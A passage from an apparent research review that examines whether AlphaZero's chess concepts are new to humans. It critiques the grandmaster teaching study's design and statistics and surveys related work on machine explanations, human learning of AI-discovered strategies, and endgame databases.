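But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and results from language models are mixed. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) scores a text by its distance from the model's training data. One person, who did not know which model had written which answer, compared 149 pairs of answers and agreed with the score about which was more novel 83.22% of the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined a measure based on how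 improbable a language model rates a text. Four models gave consistent results, but the measure had little or no correlation with human judgements of novelty.

No one has checked the chess score in this way. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed, so we can't tell from their remarks about "something new" whether the rejected concepts would have seemed any more familiar. Showing grandmasters a mix of puzzles from accepted and rejected concepts, without saying which were which, would test this directly.

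### Concepts that upset other concepts

The novelty score favours concepts that lie outside the main directions of human games. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept frustration* to a similar assumption in interpretability research, that machine representations are valuable only when they are independent of human concepts. They propose that a machine concept can matter because it disrupts the relations among concepts people already have.

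One illustration is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean shortens both. Because the traveller lacks the concept of depth, the two familiar concepts appear to contradict each other.

To make this precise, take two known concepts, a and b, and a machine direction, m. Measure the similarity of each pair on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are "frustrated" if

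sign of sim(a, b) ≠ sign of [sim(a, m) × sim(b, m)]

The two polar distances have a negative similarity with each other, and depth has a negative similarity with each of them. The product of depth's two negative similarities is positive, which conflicts with the negative similarity between the polar distances. Parisini and colleagues give more weight to directions that strongly affect a classifier's prediction in uncertain cases, rather than using ordinary geometric similarity, so that the comparison reflects what matters for the task.

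In 50 simulations of each world, frustration averaged 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat one, while ordinary similarity did not distinguish the two. The flat world was supposed to have no frustration, so the measure evidently picks up a lot of noise, perhaps partly because it takes the most frustrating direction among many.

The team also tried it on real data, including 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other in these headlines, but intensity rises with both. The average frustration between positive and negative sentiment was 0.045 when the model's list of known concepts left out intensity, compared with 0.005 when the list included it. An experiment on telling gulls from terns in photographs gave a similar result. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, at p = 0.0488.

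The idea suits the queen sacrifice rather well, though Parisini and colleagues do not apply it to chess. Players expect material and winning chances to rise together, but AlphaZero's plan gives up material and improves its winning chances. On this account, the plan could matter even if every part of it were familiar, though the novelty score might exclude it for resembling human play too closely.

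But a concept can frustrate known concepts without being new. Under ordinary similarity, the known concepts (2, 1) and (−2, 1) oppose each other. The direction (0, 1) frustrates them because it is positively similar to both, yet it is just their average. Queen sacrifices also break the usual link between material and winning, and players knew about them long before AlphaZero. A measure of frustration could identify the concepts most likely to change how a player thinks, but someone would still have to check whether players already think that way.

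## What the grandmasters were taught and how they did

Schut and colleagues tried to teach 13 of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. Their preprint thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, identifies them as the participants. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700, which put them all in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. The article's abstract calls them all former or current world champions. That is true if women's and blitz titles count, though Gukesh won his title in December 2024, more than a year after the preprint appeared. Kramnik had co-written the earlier probing study, so at least one of the four already knew AlphaZero's play well.

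### The three phases

In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations. In phase 3, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. The team split each concept's puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random, and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

Three players worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four. No two players shared a concept, because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which concepts people would be able to learn and wanted to try as many as possible. As a result, a bad score could reflect either the concept or the player. According to the article, each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this evidently counts the phase 1 puzzles again in phase 2. Each player saw 24 or 32 different positions.

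Schut's thesis gives time limits of two hours for phase 1, one for phase 2 and two for phase 3. Two hours allows ten minutes a puzzle for a player with 12 puzzles and seven and a half for the player with 16. The grandmasters worked at home, in their own time. For each position, they wrote down their thoughts and either the move they would play or a ranked list of candidates.

The phase 2 material contained no explanation in words. The team ran a search of up to 10,000 simulations on each puzzle and pruned the result to the most-visited line, plus the second and third choices over the first couple of moves. The grandmasters therefore had to work out each shared idea from four unlabelled examples, with about five minutes for each.

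The team also screened the puzzles, keeping a position only if AlphaZero's evaluation of it matched the results of self-play from there and stayed stable along the lines shown. They removed positions with a theoretically known solution, and positions where the checkpoint from step 512,000, the version 75 Elo points weaker, preferred the same move as the final AlphaZero. They did not require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, since this would have left mostly short tactical puzzles.

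That last decision affects the marking, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A player who chose an equally good alternative scored nothing. For example, in the puzzle where AlphaZero forces a draw by pushing a pawn to g4, other moves also draw. Schut reports that in phase 3 players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which also counted as wrong.

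A right move also counted as wrong if the reasoning in the player's notes was wrong. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but someone has to judge the reasoning, and Schut's description of the marking doesn't mention hiding from the markers which phase an answer came from. A player apparently didn't need to see the whole plan to be marked correct. In one phase 3 puzzle, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's knight move to f4 but missed its surprising follow-up two moves later, a retreat by the other knight to its starting square. Schut still says the grandmaster found the best continuation.

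### The scores

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Gain as printed | Gain from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 | +42% | 41.7 points |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 | +25% | 25.0 points |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 | +16% | 16.7 points |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 | +6% | 9.2 points |

The fourth row is inconsistent. Going from 6/16 (37.5%) to 7/15 (46.7%) is a gain of about 9 percentage points, but the printed gain is 6, which would fit 7/16. The preprint and Schut's thesis both give this player 38% and then 44%, which also fits 7/16. Either the 15 is a misprint, or the team dropped a puzzle for the article and didn't update the gain.

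Before any teaching, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles. That is a respectable score, since the puzzles were constructed so that the 512,000-step checkpoint's network would fail all of them. However, the network had to choose without searching, while the grandmasters had several minutes to think. After the teaching, the grandmasters solved 24 of 51.

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues take this to suggest that "the majority of concepts were learnable by humans". But with four puzzles per phase, scores will vary a lot by luck. If nobody learned anything and a grandmaster had a 36% chance of solving any puzzle in either phase (the success rate for the whole test), scores would on average rise for 4.6 of the 13 concepts, fall for 4.6 and stay the same for 3.7. The actual result is clearly better than that, but a few of the eight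 improvements could easily be luck. The lack of improvement on the other five concepts could also have several causes.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

The simplest test pools all the puzzles and compares 25.0% with 47.1%:

z = (0.471 − 0.250) / √(0.359 × 0.641 × (1/52 + 1/51)) ≈ 2.3

Here 0.359 is the success rate over both phases. If teaching had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

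This treats the 103 answers as independent, which they are not. A player who sees the idea behind one puzzle may use it to solve the next, and a tired player may miss several. The pooled result also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who went from no correct answers to five. Without that player, the totals are 13/40 and 19/39, z falls to about 1.5, and p rises to 0.14.

The first grandmaster's result is harder to explain by an unlucky split of the puzzles. If this player could have solved five of the 24 anyway, a random split would put all five in phase 3 only about 2% of the time. But this is the most striking of four results, so it is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only one.

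Another approach is to count concepts instead of puzzles. Leaving out the three that didn't change, 8 of 10 improved. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, the probability of 8 or more improvements would be

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055

and allowing for an equally lopsided result in the other direction doubles this to 0.11. This sign test ignores the size of the gains, so it tends to miss real effects in small samples. But it does show that the count of 8 against 2 is not strong evidence by itself.

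A t-test on the four gains, treating each grandmaster as a single observation, gives a p-value of about 0.045 if the fourth player's score is 7/15 and about 0.058 if it is 7/16. The result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only if 7/15 is the correct score.

Schut and colleagues instead report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error does not fit the published counts.

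A standard error measures how far an average might be off by chance. For 13 gains it is normally their standard deviation divided by √13, so it is smallest when the gains are as similar as possible. The gains here are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. The most similar set that fits is

+2, +2, +2, +2, +2, +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1

The squares of these numbers add up to 25, so

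standard deviation = √((25 − 11²/13) / 12) ≈ 1.14

standard error = 1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32

Any other set that fits the published counts gives a larger standard error, so the true value is at least 0.32, more than two and a half times the reported value.

Neither the article's main text nor Schut's thesis, which repeats both numbers, explains how the team calculated 0.12. One guess is that the team mistakenly reported the square of the standard error, since 0.35² is about 0.12. Another is that they divided by the square root of the number of puzzles (104) instead of the number of concepts (13), which would also give roughly 0.12.

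The mismatch changes how convincing the result is. With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven standard errors above zero, and chance alone would almost never produce a gain that large. With 0.32, it is 2.7 standard errors above zero, and p is about 0.02. That is the best case, because more uneven gains would weaken the result. Outsiders can't compute the exact value because the researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

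These tests make it fairly likely that the four grandmasters' improvement in phase 3 was real, but they provide very little evidence about any single concept. They also can't establish why the players improved, because there was no untaught comparison group. In the article's abstract, Schut and colleagues call the study "preliminary" and present the result as a proof of concept, which is about as much as the data support.

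### A concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned

Schut's thesis describes one of the improved concepts in detail. The grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. In chess notation, 9.Bg5 means that White's ninth move puts a bishop on g5. Three dots after the number indicate a move by Black.

In the first puzzle, the grandmaster played 9.Be3. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5 to provoke the pawn move h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. The resulting position is the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. White has in effect given Black a free move, which is normally a bad idea.

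But the extra pawn move works against Black in one of the lines that AlphaZero considers:

1. Black castles, which puts the king behind the weakened pawns.
2. The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there.
3. Black moves a knight to g4. This opens a diagonal, so that Black's bishop attacks the queen.
4. White ignores the threat and captures the knight with a pawn.
5. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

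Most queen sacrifices win something quickly, but this one brings no immediate checkmate and works only because Black's pawn is on h6. AlphaZero's bishop move on move 9 therefore makes the sacrifice possible on move 13.

The grandmaster may not have learned this from the puzzle. The calculations Schut prints beside it, which are only part of AlphaZero's search, don't include the queen sacrifice, and the grandmaster's quoted comment doesn't mention it. The grandmaster calls 9.Bg5 "clever" for more ordinary reasons. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and then push a pawn to f5, but this plan is worse with the pawn on h6. The pawn also "serves as a hook", meaning that White can later attack it with a pawn on g5 and open lines towards the king. These are good reasons, but a grandmaster could explain all of them in familiar terms. The researchers found the potentially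 new part, the sacrifice, in their own analysis of the search.

Schut describes four puzzles for this concept, two from each phase:

| Phase | AlphaZero's move | What it does | Grandmaster's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.Bg5 | Provokes a weakening pawn move | 9.Be3 |
| 1 | 21.Qd2 | Keeps a black knight out of e4 and prepares the pawn push b4 | 21.g5 |
| 3 | 24.Bb3 | Forces a black rook into passive defence of a pawn | Same as AlphaZero |
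| 3 | 22...Bc6 | Discourages White from pushing a pawn to f4 | Same as AlphaZero |

The two phase 3 solutions are subtle but not outlandish. After 24.Bb3, Black has to move the rook from e8 to d8 to guard a pawn, and White can then start play on the other side of the board. After 22...Bc6, White can still push the pawn to f4, but if Black captures it, White has to recapture with a rook and is left with weak pawns. Recapturing with a pawn would lose the pawn on e4.

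Schut and colleagues describe the idea shared by the four puzzles as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and "prophylactic" goals, where prophylactic means preventing the opponent's plans. They concede that what the puzzles have in common is unclear. The description fits all four, but it would also fit much ordinary grandmaster chess.

This makes the improvement from 0/4 to 2/4 hard to interpret. The grandmaster may have learned AlphaZero's concept without being able to name it, as is common with chess skills. Or the grandmaster may already have been able to solve those two phase 3 puzzles on the first day. If so, a random split of the eight puzzles would have put both in phase 3 with a probability of 6/28, or 21%.

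### A concept that a grandmaster did not learn

The other concept that Schut presents at length is much easier to put into words. AlphaZero accepts less material for more space, meaning territory that its pawns have secured and its pieces can use. Most players know that this can be a good trade, but it is hard to judge when.

In the phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn down. AlphaZero plays 33.g4, pushing a pawn in front of its own king rather than trying to win the lost pawn back. The plan is to advance slowly on that side while Black's pieces stand passively. The grandmaster chose the same move. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player found the plan convincing and remarked that White is "not in a hurry", but admitted missing one detail, a quiet queen move to g2 that supports the advance.

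In the phase 3 puzzle, AlphaZero again pushes a pawn instead of taking the material, playing 18.a4. The grandmaster considered the move but rejected it because Black can reply with a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed there. It pushes the pawn on to a5 and then a6, where it damages Black's pawn structure. AlphaZero also leaves its king in the centre, although most players would want to castle.

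Schut concludes that the grandmaster did not learn this concept, and suggests that it may be inherently difficult or need more examples. But the grandmaster's remarks in phase 2 show a good grasp of the general idea, and the failure came in applying it. The grandmaster found the right move, saw the objection to it, and gave the objection more weight than AlphaZero does. If knowing a concept includes knowing how much it should count in a given position, four examples may be far too few to teach it, even to a grandmaster.

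The two cases are a little awkward for the study because the grandmaster seems to have learned the concept that the researchers struggle to describe, while the concept they describe easily wasn't learned. Each case involved only a handful of puzzles, so this could well be an accident.

### What the players said

The grandmasters mostly admired AlphaZero's moves, calling them "very interesting" and "very nice". One described a position as "very complicated". They made many of these comments after seeing the solutions, so the praise shows that the moves made sense to them in hindsight, but not that they could find similar ones themselves.

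In one puzzle, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop by capturing a pawn on h7 to attack the black king, but the attack leads only to a draw. AlphaZero plays the pawn move f3, which keeps White's advantage. The grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional" and agreed that f3 made sense, because Black has no way to break through. But the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's idea technically strong and still "within [the] human perspective".

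In another position, AlphaZero moves its queen to the corner square a1, which looks dangerous because Black is ready to attack White's king on the other side of the board. The grandmaster said that keeping the queens on the board would be a real worry. AlphaZero can keep them on because it has calculated that a knight move to e6, followed by a bishop move to h3, keeps White's position secure. Schut attributes this difference to computing capacity, since a player who can't calculate that far has good reason to avoid the risk. A grandmaster who misses such a move may therefore understand the idea behind it but be unable to check that it is safe.

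## What a learner's improvement can show about newness

Suppose the grandmasters' improvement was real, as it probably was. To conclude that they learned a chess concept new to humanity, we have to accept three further claims:

1. The grandmaster failed the puzzles at first, and so lacked the concept.
2. The grandmaster did better on new puzzles after the teaching, and so acquired that concept.
3. What the best players lack, humanity lacks.

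Schut and colleagues need an argument like this to use the teaching as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack, though they don't set it out this way.

The evidence of newness comes from the initial failure. Improvement shows that a player can learn a concept, which is just as true of everything in a beginner's book. It may even count slightly against newness. When a player has failed at first, seeing that player improve multiplies the odds that the concept was new by

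P(player improves, if the concept was new) / P(player improves, if the player already knew it)

A player who knew the idea but overlooked it may only need a reminder, while a player who lacked it has to work it out from four examples. If reminders worked 80% of the time and lessons 50%, improvement would be about 0.63 times as likely for a new concept as for a known one, and seeing it would lower the chance that the concept was new from 50% to 38%. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to see why improvement would be much more likely for a new concept than for a known one.

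A learner's improvement helps to show that there was something coherent to learn. Grandmasters would also fail on a set of unrelated hard positions, but there would be no single idea that they lacked. If studying four positions from a set helps them with four others, the positions probably share something.

### Failing a puzzle without lacking the idea

In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess writer doubts how much the grandmasters learned. The writer argues that players often know a concept and spot it in a position, but reject the move it suggests because they miss something critical a few moves later. Weighing several ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them.

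The queen sacrifice that works only with Black's pawn on h6 is a good example. To see on move 9 why the pawn matters, White has to look eleven single moves ahead, past the loss of the queen, and judge the resulting position correctly. A player could know both ideas well, provoking pawn weaknesses and giving up a queen for long-term pressure, and still not see that they combine here.

The researchers could separate knowledge from calculation by showing a grandmaster the position after the sacrifice, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and asking who stands better. A player who judged both positions as AlphaZero does would already have the positional idea, and would have missed the move only because it was so far away. None of the study's three phases included such a question.

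Weak calculation accounts for the failures in phase 1, though, but not for the improvement in phase 3, because nobody gets much better at calculating after an hour of study. An hour can change which moves a player considers worth calculating.

A grandmaster's initial failure and later improvement could both be explained by a difference between their priorities and AlphaZero's. In phase 1, a grandmaster who prefers the move that sets a human opponent more problems gets no credit if AlphaZero prefers another. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmaster has a good idea of which answers count, so their score could rise in phase 3 without any change in what they know or believe about chess.

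### Priming and style

Schut and colleagues also raise the possibility that the teaching primed the grandmasters to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general, rather than helping them understand particular concepts. They argue that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas, which makes them "arguably less susceptible" to priming than weaker players. They add that the size of the effect is unclear.

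The reply has some force, because the grandmasters knew from the start that they were solving puzzles, which is already a strong hint that the obvious move may be wrong. But players usually expect a puzzle to have a forcing solution that wins something, and many of AlphaZero's solutions were quiet moves that improved a piece or restrained the opponent. A player who has seen several such solutions will know to look for quiet moves as well as surprising ones. Experience might even strengthen this priming, since an expert needs fewer examples to notice what a set of problems has in common.

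The grandmasters could also have picked up AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who learned only those two habits in phase 2 might well do better on the puzzles for every concept, but it would be hard to call what they learned new to humanity. As Schut and colleagues note, the book *Game Changer* had already analysed some of AlphaZero's prominent motifs in detail, and other researchers had asked whether human players were adopting its ideas.

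The AI students, too, improved in general as well as on the concept they were taught. The researchers could partly separate the two gains because the AI experiment, unlike the grandmaster test, had a control group and a second test on random positions.

### A control group for grandmasters

A better version of the grandmaster test would compare three groups on the same phase 3 puzzles:

| What the group studies in phase 2 | What could raise its score |
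|---|---|
| AlphaZero's solutions for the concept being tested | Practice, AlphaZero's style, the concept |
| AlphaZero's solutions for other concepts, equally difficult | Practice, AlphaZero's style |
| The phase 1 puzzles again, without solutions | Practice |

The difference between the top two rows would estimate how much the players gained from the particular concept. The difference between the bottom two would estimate the combined effect of priming and style.

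World-class grandmasters are scarce, so it would make sense for each player to serve as their own control. One player could study the solutions for concepts A to C and then take a test on A to F, while another studied D to F and took the same test. Each concept would then be tested on both a player who had studied it and one who had not, so differences in puzzle difficulty would largely cancel out.

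A rough calculation gives the number of answers required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p and q at the usual 5% level, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers. Suppose players solve 47% of the puzzles for taught concepts, as they did in phase 3, and 25% for untaught ones, as in phase 1. Then n is about 71, or six players with twelve puzzles of each kind. But if half the original gain came from practice and style, players would solve about 36% of the untaught puzzles. In that case n rises to about 311, which would take 26 players. Both figures treat answers as independent, so the true requirements are probably higher. A study that could detect a purely conceptual gain might therefore miss a partly conceptual one.

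Even a clear result would not settle the first claim. A player who already knew concept A and only needed reminding of it would also improve more on A than on D. The comparison would show that the gain was specific to the concept, but the researchers would still need something like the question about the pawn on h6 to find out whether the player had lacked the concept beforehand.

### From one grandmaster to everyone

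The study's design weakens the step from the best players to humanity, which otherwise looks like the safest of the three. No two grandmasters worked on the same concept, so the human evidence that nobody knows a given concept is one player's result on four puzzles.

If half of the world's top players know an idea, a randomly chosen one has a 50% chance of not knowing it, but the chance that four chosen at random all lack it is only 1 in 16. Giving the same three or four concepts to all four players would have produced much stronger evidence that those concepts were new, though the study could then have tried far fewer. Trying many concepts was a reasonable way to study teachability, but it was poorly suited to testing whether the concepts were new.

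A player's rating is also an imperfect guide to what that player knows. A lower-rated specialist in one opening may understand its typical positions better than a world champion who never plays it. The novelty score has problems, but it draws on positions from many grandmasters' games, so it is probably better evidence of what humanity as a whole knows than any single player's failure.

### Michie's criterion

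The idea of testing a machine's knowledge by having it teach people is much older than AlphaZero. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three standards that the machine learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed for learning machines in 1988. A "weak" learner predicts better as it gets more data. A "strong" learner also states its hypotheses in symbolic form, for example as logical rules. An "ultra-strong" learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

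Michie's standard therefore has a comparison group built in:

effect of teaching = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying the examples alone

Both scores come from new examples. The study measured only something like the first score for the grandmasters. Measuring the second would have required grandmasters who studied the same puzzles without AlphaZero's solutions.

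Muggleton and colleagues ran what they call the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, using 43 cognitive science students and an invented chemistry problem. They gave 22 students positive and negative examples of a relation between substances and asked them to work out the rule. Thirteen tried to write it down, and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test about the relation. They then read the rule that a machine learning program had found from the same examples, and their average on a second test rose to 5.24.

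Some of that rise could come from practice. But a separate group of 21 students, who saw the rule without first attempting the problem, averaged 4.33. The fairest comparison is between 4.33 and 1.76, since both scores come from first attempts, and that difference is still large.

Muggleton and colleagues took a family tree and replaced the people and their relations with chemical terms. The hidden rule students had to find was the definition of a grandparent. Every student presumably knew what a grandparent was, but they failed to find the rule, and they did much better on new questions once they were shown a machine's rule. In chess, the same pattern is supposed to reveal a concept people lacked.

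The students may have lacked only the knowledge that this familiar relation applied to the unfamiliar substances. Similarly, the grandmasters might know an idea well but not recognise it in the positions where AlphaZero uses it. Whether this counts as a new concept depends on which sense of "new" we use. Michie's standard doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns whether a machine can improve human performance, and a machine can do that with knowledge people already have.

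### When teaching makes learners worse

A machine's explanation can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using a disguised version of noughts and crosses. They first tried the ordinary game with three groups of people and saw no consistent effect, partly because many players were already good at it. They then replaced the grid with three islands of three territories each. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, but the lines are no longer visible.

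The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half practised on example positions and saw the correct moves. The other half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of rules that a program had learned. Everyone then took a second test on positions winnable in one, two or three moves.

| Positions winnable in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
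| One move | No clear difference |
| Two moves | Better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The short rule for winning in two moves is to create two threats and leave the opponent with none. To win in three, the player has to create exactly one threat, let the opponent block it, and then be able to use the two-move rule. Ai and colleagues propose that explanations help only inside a "cognitive window", where the rule is small enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. On this account, the one-move rule didn't help because it was no easier than looking for the win, and the three-move rule didn't help because it was too long to learn. The account fits the results, but with only three kinds of position, many others would too.

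The concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve may have been learnable but poorly taught by AlphaZero's search lines. Nor does a rise in scores guarantee that the teaching helped. If grandmasters who studied the puzzles on their own would have gone from 25% to 55%, then the actual score of 47% would mean that AlphaZero's solutions had held them back. There is no reason to believe this happened, but the study's data can't rule it out.

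Learners may also improve by finding something that the teacher never taught. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without a programming background to sort objects by weight, using a balance that compares two at a time. The target was merge sort, which merges short sorted lists into longer ones. People understood more when they learned merging before sorting than in the opposite order. Learning merging first also led people to rediscover divide-and-conquer strategies, which split a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. In a sorting task, researchers can tell which strategy someone used from the order of the comparisons. A correct chess move gives much less information about how the player found it, which is one reason the grandmasters' written notes matter.

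The grandmasters might have learned more from examples of one concept, ordered from easy to hard, than they did from unlabelled puzzles, but such a sequence would also have given them a stronger hint about what to look for.

### Explanations written by language models

A trial by Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, includes the comparison missing from the grandmaster test. They tried to teach people to find faults by choosing the test that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields 0.54 bits. People learned the strategy on electrical circuits, then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and searches through an ordered list. Their scores depended on how much information their chosen test would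 yield.

A program learned the strategy as logical rules, and language models turned the rules into explanations. Human experts checked the best-rated explanations for errors and chose which to use. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations written by experts.

The planned analysis found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Among them, the experts' explanations led to better scores on circuits than either learning alone or the language models' explanations, which again gave no advantage over learning alone. The researchers chose this split after the main result, so this finding is only suggestive.

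Before the trial, Ai and colleagues had language models rate different kinds of explanation. The models rated the automatically written ones higher than the simpler templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. They apparently gave higher ratings for detail and structure, while the experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision rule. The automatically written explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models, so more recent ones might do better. But the mismatch is a warning for the chess study, which used an AI student to select concepts for human pupils, because what a machine judges easy to learn may not be easy for people.

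### Strategies passed from machines to people

The best-controlled evidence that people can take up a strategy found by a machine comes from outside chess. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people play a game on networks of 12 points. A player makes ten moves along the links between points, and each link adds or subtracts a reward. Someone who avoids losses can take at most ten rewards of 200, for a total of 2,000. The best strategy accepts three early losses of 50 to reach a part of the network where links are worth 400:

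7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

Any score above 2,000 therefore reveals that the player used the strategy.

The researchers organised the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had trained for about five minutes on 1,000 networks. From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, copied them, and tried the same networks themselves. Nobody told them whether their teacher was human or a machine. Finally, they solved four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

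Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, people in the second generation scored an estimated 405 points more than those in the all-human populations. Three generations later, when nobody could learn from a machine directly, the gap was still 229 points. The strategy survived among human players in every generation in 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines and died out in the other 6.

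This design addresses several problems with the grandmaster test. People in the all-human populations also practised, watched other players and copied their moves, so none of these can explain the gap. The networks were all different, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route. Players' written notes also give direct evidence of what they learned. In each later generation of the populations that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of players wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses. In the all-human populations almost nobody did, except in the one population where someone had discovered the strategy. The notes were not passed on, so people had learned the idea by watching moves, much as the grandmasters had to.

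A similar chain would be a demanding test for the chess concepts. A grandmaster who had studied AlphaZero's solutions would solve new puzzles, and a second grandmaster would learn only from the first one's solutions. If the second grandmaster improved more on the concept being taught than on others, the gain would be hard to attribute to seeing AlphaZero's style directly. But six populations lost a strategy that takes one sentence to describe, so a subtle chess idea could easily disappear after one step even if the first grandmaster had learned it.

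The experiment also provides much better evidence of initial failure than the chess study does, because Brinkmann and colleagues measured how often unaided people found the strategy. The rate was one in 600. But the underlying idea is old. Anyone who has paid for training or sacrificed a pawn for an attack has accepted a loss for a larger gain later. People missed the strategy in this game because they avoided losses and had only a few practice networks to explore. People can therefore find a strategy very rarely in a particular setting even when the idea behind it is not new to humanity.

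Brinkmann and colleagues also had to adjust the game's difficulty to get this result. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help from machines. When a strategy required a long and exact sequence of moves, people could neither learn it nor pass it on.

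## What would make a machine concept alien

In the network game, players could not learn strategies that needed a long, exact sequence of moves. But they had only a few practice networks and no explanations, so people might still be able to learn such strategies under other conditions. Calling a machine's concept alien requires the same caution. A concept may be far from what people know because it is unfamiliar, or because people could not learn it with any amount of teaching, and these possibilities call for very different evidence.

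### Four degrees

| Degree | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Sayable | Unfamiliar, but existing words can convey it | People learn it from a description |
| Showable | People learn it only from many examples or with the help of a new word | Descriptions fail and examples work |
| Unlearned | Machines use it, and everyone who has tried to learn it has failed | A record of serious attempts |
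| Unlearnable | No human mind could acquire it | An argument, since no list of failures is long enough |

Only concepts in the last two degrees could be alien. If good enough attempts have been made and still no one has learned a concept, it is alien in practice, though someone may learn it later. A concept that no one could ever learn would be alien in principle, if that idea is coherent.

A single concept can span two degrees of alienness. AlphaZero's tendency to trade material for space can be described in outline, but how much weight to give the space may only be something that can be shown through examples.

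### Learnable by whom, how and in how long

"Learnable" is shorthand for a longer claim:

learner L, taught by method M for time T, reaches standard S on new examples of concept C

One person learning C is enough to show that people can learn it. Showing that they can't requires ruling out every human learner, every method and any length of time, so a successful attempt is much more conclusive than a failed one. The grandmaster test tried one player and one method for each chess concept, on a five-hour schedule that included a single hour of study.

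In the chess study, a concept counts as teachable if a learner does better on unseen examples after being taught it. A learner can meet that standard and still be far worse than the machine, so a concept can count as teachable even if most of it has not been taught.

### Chess endgame databases

An endgame database lists the correct result for every position with a given set of pieces. A program builds it backwards, starting with positions that White has already won and giving them the value 0. It then applies two rules again and again:

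value with White to move = 1 + the smallest value among positions White can reach

value with Black to move = the largest value among positions Black can reach, once all of them have values

The value is the number of moves White needs to win against the best defence. If a position never receives a value, White can't force a win from it. A player with the database can play perfectly by looking up the value of the position each legal move leads to, but the database contains no reasons for the moves.

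In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a database for king and two bishops against king and knight. Endgame theorists had believed that the defender could draw by reaching the Kling–Horwitz position. The database proved that the bishops generally win, if we ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

John Roycroft, an endgame expert who had advised Thompson on his programs, then tried to master this ending from the database. His employer, IBM, lent him to Donald Michie from April 1984 to October 1985. Michie proposed his standard for "ultra-strong" learning a few years later. Roycroft published his account in 1988 as "Expert Against Oracle".

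Roycroft had advantages that the players in the grandmaster test lacked. He had a year and a half to study one narrow subject, and he could look up any position in a database that was never wrong. But "mastery" could mean winning as fast as the database does, winning eventually, or being able to tell another player how to win, and a person might manage one of these without the others.

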